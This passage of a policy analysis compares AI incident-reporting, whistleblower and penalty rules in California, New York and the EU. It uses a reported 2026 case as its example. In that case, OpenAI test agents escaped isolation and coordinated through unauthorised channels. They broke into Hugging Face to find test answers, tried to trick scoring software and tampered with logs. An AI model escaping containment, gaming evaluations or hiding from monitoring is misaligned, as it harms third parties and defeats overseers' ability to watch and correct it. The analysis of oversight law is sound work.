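New York's reporting trigger is harder to postpone than California's. A developer in California could say it hadn't discovered an incident yet because its lawyers were still deciding whether the event qualified. Under the New York State Senate's text, the 72-hour reporting period starts once the developer knows facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion. The Code is similar, since a signatory must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

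SB 53's 24-hour reports go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, and not necessarily to the office that administers the law. This duty doesn't cover every imminent threat. Suppose a developer learns that a gang has stolen its model's weights and plans to attack a hospital with them tomorrow. A sensible company would call the police, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to, because nobody has been hurt yet and the theft therefore isn't a critical safety incident.

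Under the Code, a developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a cyberattack, presumably because a breach can keep spreading while the developer writes its report.

The reports differ even more than the deadlines. The state form has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

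The European Commission's text of the Code requires the first report to cover seven items, including the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed.

Both states may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is roughly as strict or stricter. New York would still receive copies of the reports, but California's statute doesn't require copies, so Cal OES could lose its direct source of information.

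### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been isolated reached the internet, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and credentials, and gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

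Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand the significance of those messages, and the testing resumed. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems around 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. An alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and OpenAI linked it to the attack the next day. It told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

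### Whether California's definition covered it

The break-in clearly falls outside three of the four kinds of incident. Two of them, involving model weights and loss of control, require a death or an injury. Nobody has reported either, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. The third involves catastrophic risk, the definition of which covers unattended cyberattacks, but nothing public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

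The deception entry comes much closer to applying. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only this entry, and only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article from San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, is therefore too broad in saying that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. It had switched off some safeguards to get an accurate measurement, but it hadn't asked the agents to deceive OpenAI.

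There is some evidence that they did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found agents spending days trying to trick the software that scored the test into accepting cheats. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, which looks like subverting the developer's monitoring. Tricking the scoring software is a weaker example, because that software is meant to mark answers, not control the agents. OpenAI could also argue that the agents wanted a better score and had no particular interest in hiding from its staff.

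The deception would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal, which makes the episode look less menacing. A month later the company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That seems to imply some increase in the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, though a court might want proof that the deception itself, and not the hacking, showed the increase.

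California officials took the narrower view. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said the law was never meant to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies.

Neither remark explains why the deception entry didn't apply. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the logs. The break-in came close enough to meeting the definition that Cal OES should give its reasons, since developers will use this case to judge what they can leave unreported.

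SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, though he expected more work as AI developed. By September he was more critical of the compromise behind it. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," he told Mission Local. He is probably right, given SB 1047's broader definition. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

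No public evidence shows that OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES. It might have filed one voluntarily without the public knowing, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. California later sued OpenAI over the break-in under other laws.

New York's act wasn't in force. Its definition would have raised the same questions, although the DFS office might have answered them differently.

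### Whether the EU duties covered it

An attack by AI agents on another company fits the Code's entry for a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code. The attack fits the Act's own definition less well, because someone would have to argue that the stolen data and the cost of the clean-up amounted to serious harm to property, or that the agents' access to private data breached fundamental rights.

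Another difficulty is that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argued that Article 55 applies once a developer places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one. The Code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its preamble includes development before release in that lifecycle. But that may only mean the development of a model that is later placed on the market.

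This problem mostly doesn't arise with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had already released it and the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The duty can therefore apply even when the version that misbehaved was a less restricted one in the developer's own laboratory. OpenAI might still argue that Sol's part in the attack was too small to be serious on its own.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) similarly concludes that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. If agents broke into a hospital next year and all ran on unreleased models, the developer would have a much stronger argument for not reporting it.

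OpenAI informed the European Commission "bilaterally" before going public, according to a Commission official quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official said Anthropic had done the same before it disclosed on 30 July that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The official described a briefing and said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". It is not public whether OpenAI also filed a formal incident report on the break-in.

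In October, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the requests concerned both companies' incidents, and the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts still disagree about whether the Act applies.

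Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so on that count the deadlines made no difference. The reporting period may have started earlier, because none of the three texts settles whether a company has "discovered" something when one team has seen it but the people in charge haven't understood it. If the late-May observations counted as discovery, OpenAI missed every deadline by weeks.

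Reporting was also uneven in two other cases. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly as messages to each other. OpenAI filed an EU incident report, but a Commission spokesperson wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it reported without undue delay. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no official report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

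### The changes OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development.

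OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose its private data. The word "could" means that an attack would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would qualify. The proposal's focus on training and evaluation changes less than it seems to, because SB 53 already covers internal use and California's form includes a question about it.

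The proposal would still miss a lot. The agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own network wouldn't count by itself, because it didn't bypass a third party's controls. The German wiki incident probably wouldn't count either, since nobody has shown that the agents took anything confidential. A regulator could learn something from both events about whether developers can control their models.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the protections may be necessary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that OpenAI itself argued in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb such costs. The objection seems manageable, because few small companies train models with more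 than 10^26 operations and the legislature could limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers.

OpenAI's request appears to have led to nothing in 2026. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the company made the request. In November, Ziosi still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as work California has to do. Lawmakers can return to the subject in 2027.

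### What incidents can reveal about rare catastrophes

The break-in produced evidence that no forecast was likely to contain. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answer, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI also checked how they had found it.

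Incident reports also help estimate risk when catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose developers had to report every escape from a test environment, and in one year they reported 60. In 12 of those cases the agents reached another organisation's systems, and none of the 12 ended in catastrophe. These reports would give a fair estimate of how often an escape leads to an intrusion, about 20%. How often an intrusion leads to a catastrophe would remain very uncertain, because seeing no catastrophes in 12 cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 22% (at that rate, the chance of seeing none is 0.78^12, or about 5%).

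The trend would be more useful. If escapes doubled to 120 the next year, with the same amount of testing and quality of monitoring, the risk from this route would probably have doubled too, whatever the unknown last step is. Chance could easily explain a rise from two to four, but not a rise from 60 to 120. This is the main argument for reporting small events. Under the state definitions, a regulator might receive no reports in either year and see no change.

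Incident counts can mislead when some companies monitor their models better than others. If one developer has 10 escapes and notices nine, while another has 50 and notices five, the more careful company will look almost twice as dangerous. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that this didn't mean other companies had had none. Meta disclosed one within days. Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice. Cal OES and the DFS office accept reports from the public, which helps a little, and the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in news stories, social media and research papers.

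A count also doesn't show what caused the incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the root of the problem. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. California's form could be complete without any of these findings. The Code's final report comes closer because it must include a root cause and any safeguard failures. That information would have been valuable here because METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards worked or how it had handled the problem.

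### What the agencies must publish

Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report covers the incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, and leaves out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If the office keeps to its view of the Hugging Face break-in, it won't have to include the best-known AI incident of 2026.

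It will also be hard to keep developers anonymous when there are so few of them. If the report mentions one incident involving a cyberattack on another company, most readers will guess which developer was involved, so officials may remove the details that make the account useful.

New York's DFS office must produce its first report by 1 January 2028. The report must include the same kind of anonymised summary, along with any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe an event like the Hugging Face break-in even if the event fell outside the legal definition.

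The Code doesn't require the AI Office to publish anything about the incident reports it receives, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to them. The public knows about OpenAI's report on the German wiki only from a spokesperson's answers to journalists.

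## How violations come to light and what they cost

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give three biologists two weeks with a new model, but gives them only four days. It releases the model on schedule, nothing goes wrong, and it writes in its transparency report that outside experts took part. The developer has broken SB 53, but only its own staff and the biologists know. Whether the law deters this depends on both the chance that somebody finds out and the size of the penalty.

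### How a breach could become known

So far, outsiders have mostly relied on documents that developers published or on damage they could see. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex (reported by Nolan) on OpenAI's own system card. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because the agents were in its systems. A shortened test provides neither kind of evidence, since the developer doesn't have to publish how long the test lasted and there is no victim to complain.

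An investigator who can demand records has a better chance of finding what a company hasn't disclosed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and served a subpoena on the 30th. According to the state's later complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27, roughly a third of them if both figures are right.

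In the complaint, the California Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of. The office says it received mostly public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged "constructively" with the office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

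A prosecutor also needs a reason to investigate, and Bonta's investigation followed a break-in that had been in the news since July. Nobody is likely to subpoena the access logs of a test that seems to have gone well. The AI Office, however, can demand records without suspecting a violation, and it could ask every signatory of the Code for its yearly self-assessment.

An office that receives records needs people who can understand them. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta's office announced in 2025 that it would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Without such people, an office could receive 10,000 pages of test logs and not notice that ten days of entries are missing.

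### False and misleading statements

Most of the evidence about a model comes from its developer, so both state laws forbid frontier developers of any size to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such a statement about how they implement or comply with their frameworks.

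The ban covers more than the documents the laws require, so a blog post or a chief executive's interview could also violate it. A developer can violate it without intending to deceive anyone, but both laws excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances.

That exception applies only if the developer's statement was both honest and reasonable. Suppose the transparency report states that the biologists had two weeks of access. If the author checked the access log and the log was wrong, the exception probably applies. If the author sincerely believed the claim but never checked the log, the statement was honest but arguably not reasonable.

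The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the ban on false ones. If a developer's framework promises outside biologists two weeks to test a model but they get only four days, the statement "outside biologists tested the model under our framework and found nothing dangerous" could still be literally true. But a reader who knows the framework would assume the biologists had the full two weeks. The developer would then have committed two violations, by cutting the test short and by giving the wrong impression of it.

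The ban on misleading statements makes what developers publish more reliable, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to remove details, because a vague statement like "one outside group took part" would be hard to call misleading.

Judgements about risk are harder to police than facts about a test, because nobody can prove that a risk described as "very low" is really moderate. The US Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in 2015, when it held that even a company's sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the company formed it. If a California court applied the same reasoning to SB 53, a developer could break the law by calling a risk very low without mentioning that its own head of biosecurity had strongly disagreed.

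### Whistleblowers in California

A member of the safety team who has seen the access log could expose the shortened test. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, and from retaliating against one who does. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

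The protection for reporting a danger matters because releasing a very dangerous model doesn't in itself violate SB 53. An employee who wanted to warn the attorney general about such a model might have no violation to report, and California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, mainly protects people who report violations.

However, the statute covers only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That plainly includes someone who tests models for weapons knowledge, and probably someone who guards the weights. It probably excludes an engineer whose job is to make training faster, and it excludes the three biologists if the company hired them as contractors.

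SB 53 leaves other employees their rights under section 1102.5, so the engineer could still report the shortened test as a violation. But SB 53 would not protect the engineer for warning that a model could kill thousands of people despite passing every test the framework promised.

The narrow definition may not cover the person who first sees something alarming, because many teams work on the same frontier model and that person may not have safety in their job description. Employers also write the job descriptions, which gives them some influence over who is protected. One defence of the definition is that safety staff know the most about these risks, and that wider protection would invite claims from employees with unrelated grievances. That seems a weak reason to exclude the engineer, because a court would still require reasonable cause.

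The list of people an employee may speak to is short too, and leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. It also leaves out Cal OES, even though that office receives the incident reports, so an employee who told Cal OES about a violation would have to rely on section 1102.5.

Covered employees get strong protection in court. An employee who sues only has to show that whistleblowing more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. The court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

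Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to whoever files one, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses a director, the company doesn't have to share it with that director. Starting on 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual summary of the whistleblower reports it has reviewed, without naming anyone.

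SB 53 does not pay whistleblowers, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases that bring in more than $1 million. Even 30% of SB 53's largest penalty would be $300,000 per violation, which might not persuade an employee with millions of dollars in company stock to report a violation.

### Whistleblowers in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. That law has protected former employees and individual contractors since 2022, and it covers reports of a serious danger to the public even if the employer has broken no law. If the three biologists worked in New York as individual contractors, they would probably have more protection than in California.

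The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors. The directive probably gives little protection to someone who works in San Francisco.

### What the penalties mean for a large company

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum EU fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies these figures to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue.

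| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can seek or impose the main penalty | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general, through a court | The Commission |
| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1.5 billion |
| Share of annual revenue | 0.002% | 0.002%, then 0.006% | 3% |
| Time the company takes to earn that much | 11 minutes | 11 minutes, then 32 minutes | 11 days |

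Suppose the company cut the biologists' test short to release the model ten days earlier, and each extra day brings in $20 million, for a total gain of $200 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so with a 50% chance of having to pay it for one violation, the expected cost is $500,000. Even if the company were certain to pay the maximum each time, it would take 200 violations to cancel out the gain. A $1.5 billion EU fine would cancel it out if the chance of paying were about 13%.

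These sums leave out legal fees, bad publicity and the use of a proven violation in later lawsuits. They also use the maximum penalty, which is rarely imposed. The penalties in California and New York are by themselves far too small to deter a company of this size.

Neither state law defines what counts as a single violation. If a company skipped three promised tests on each of four models, a court might count one violation for breaking the framework, four for the models or twelve for the tests. The maximum penalty in California would be $1 million, $4 million or $12 million. In New York, the total for twelve violations could reach $34 million if the higher maximum for later violations applies to all but the first.

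The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller developers have some duties, but neither law sets a penalty for breaking them. A smaller developer could therefore lie about catastrophic risk without facing a penalty under the act that forbids it, although other laws might apply.

### What the DFS office adds in New York

New York also has an office devoted to the RAISE Act within its Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs.

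According to the New York State Senate's text, the statement must give the company's names, addresses and three contacts. A private company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. For a public company, the threshold is 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands.

None of this shows whether a model is safe, but it tells officials whom to call and who owns the company. If a developer doesn't file, or files false information, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court. A year's delay would cost $365,000, which the company with $50 billion in revenue earns in about four minutes. The embarrassment of being missing from the office's public list might be a better incentive. (The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier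 model", a term the act never defines, but a court would probably overlook the slip.)

The office's power to require further reporting could matter much more. The act's examples of what it may require are further information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of frameworks. If the office required developers to report how long each outside test lasted, the company that gave the biologists four days would have to reveal the breach, lie about it or leave out the figure, and each choice could lead to a penalty.

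The act sets no deadline for such rules, so New York's duties can begin on 1 January 2027 even if none have been written. The department has relevant experience. Since 2017 it has had detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, which must report certain incidents within 72 hours, the same period the RAISE Act gives AI developers.

### Orders and fines from the European Commission

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer that ignores such a request can face a fine.

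The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model under Article 92 and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern. That could take months. The AI Office may start with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. After that, the developer couldn't drop a commitment on its own, whereas it can drop a promise in its California framework.

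Withdrawing a model could cost more than a fine. If the company with $50 billion in revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU from one model, each week off the market would cost it about $190 million, and eight weeks would cost as much as the maximum fine. A withdrawal order works best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because no order can retrieve every copy of weights that people have already downloaded.

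Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a requested measure. The Commission can also fine a developer for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" answers to a formal request for information. A developer that sent the AI Office blog posts instead of its incident records would risk a fine of up to 3% of turnover for that alone. SB 53 has no equivalent penalty for evading an investigator's questions.

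The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for developers with less than €500 million in turnover, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than that. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and what commitments the developer made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Since these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the known enforcement steps have been requests for information, including those about security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine may take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, an AI developer could replace the model in question several times before paying a fine.

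### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena. The complaint's first page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Xinhua and Barmann, 2026) doesn't mention SB 53 in its summaries of the state's claims either.

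The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards from its models and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

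OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in and to its stronger safeguards.

To bring these allegations under SB 53's duty to follow a framework or its ban on misleading statements, the state would have to connect OpenAI's conduct to catastrophic risk as the act defines it. It could do so by showing that OpenAI broke its safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risk, but that would mean arguing over the framework's wording, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a misleading statement about ordinary cybersecurity is enough. Cal OES had also decided that the break-in was not a reportable incident under SB 53.

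The older laws also offer better remedies. SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a false statement. In this suit, the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return any money it obtained improperly.

It also wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million users whom OpenAI misled, the total would be $5 billion. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties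 against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

The choice of laws suggests that, ten months after SB 53 took effect, the state's lawyers saw general business law as the stronger tool for the best-known AI incident of the year. It doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53. The state could still bring a separate case, and it could use a violation of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans "unlawful" practices.

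If the nuisance claim succeeds, a judge will have decided that OpenAI's experiments were unreasonably dangerous, whatever its framework allowed. That would impose a limit the developer didn't choose, which SB 53 can't do. The case could take a long time, though. Local governments in California sued paint companies over lead paint in 2000, partly on a nuisance theory, and that case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

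General laws also let more people sue. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, and the RAISE Act creates no private right to sue. But private parties can seek a court order under California's Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, are seeking such an order in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before the state's suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. Proving such a loss may be their hardest task, since a group that fears a future catastrophe may not have lost much yet.

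States without a frontier AI law can still use their general laws. After the break-in, a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI and argued that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

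Congress could end much of this state enforcement by overriding, or preempting, the laws behind it. Republicans tried twice in 2025 and failed. They first put an override in a large budget bill, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. They then tried to add a ten-year override to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed that override in a letter, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, said of the idea that "it keeps coming back", The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported.

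An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force that President Trump set up by executive order must persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress in mid-November 2026 but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects one in early 2027, after the new Congress begins, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

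SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A defence contract could therefore displace one of its duties without a vote in Congress. SB 53 also overrides local rules in California, adopted since the start of 2025, on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The effect of a federal override would depend on its wording. If Congress replaced SB 53 with similar duties, the main change might be who enforces them. If it removed the state duties without replacing them, safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States, though the EU's duties would remain. California's suit could survive even then, because the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law apply to every kind of business. An override limited to AI-specific laws would probably not affect the suit,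 while one that barred states from regulating AI models by any means could end it.
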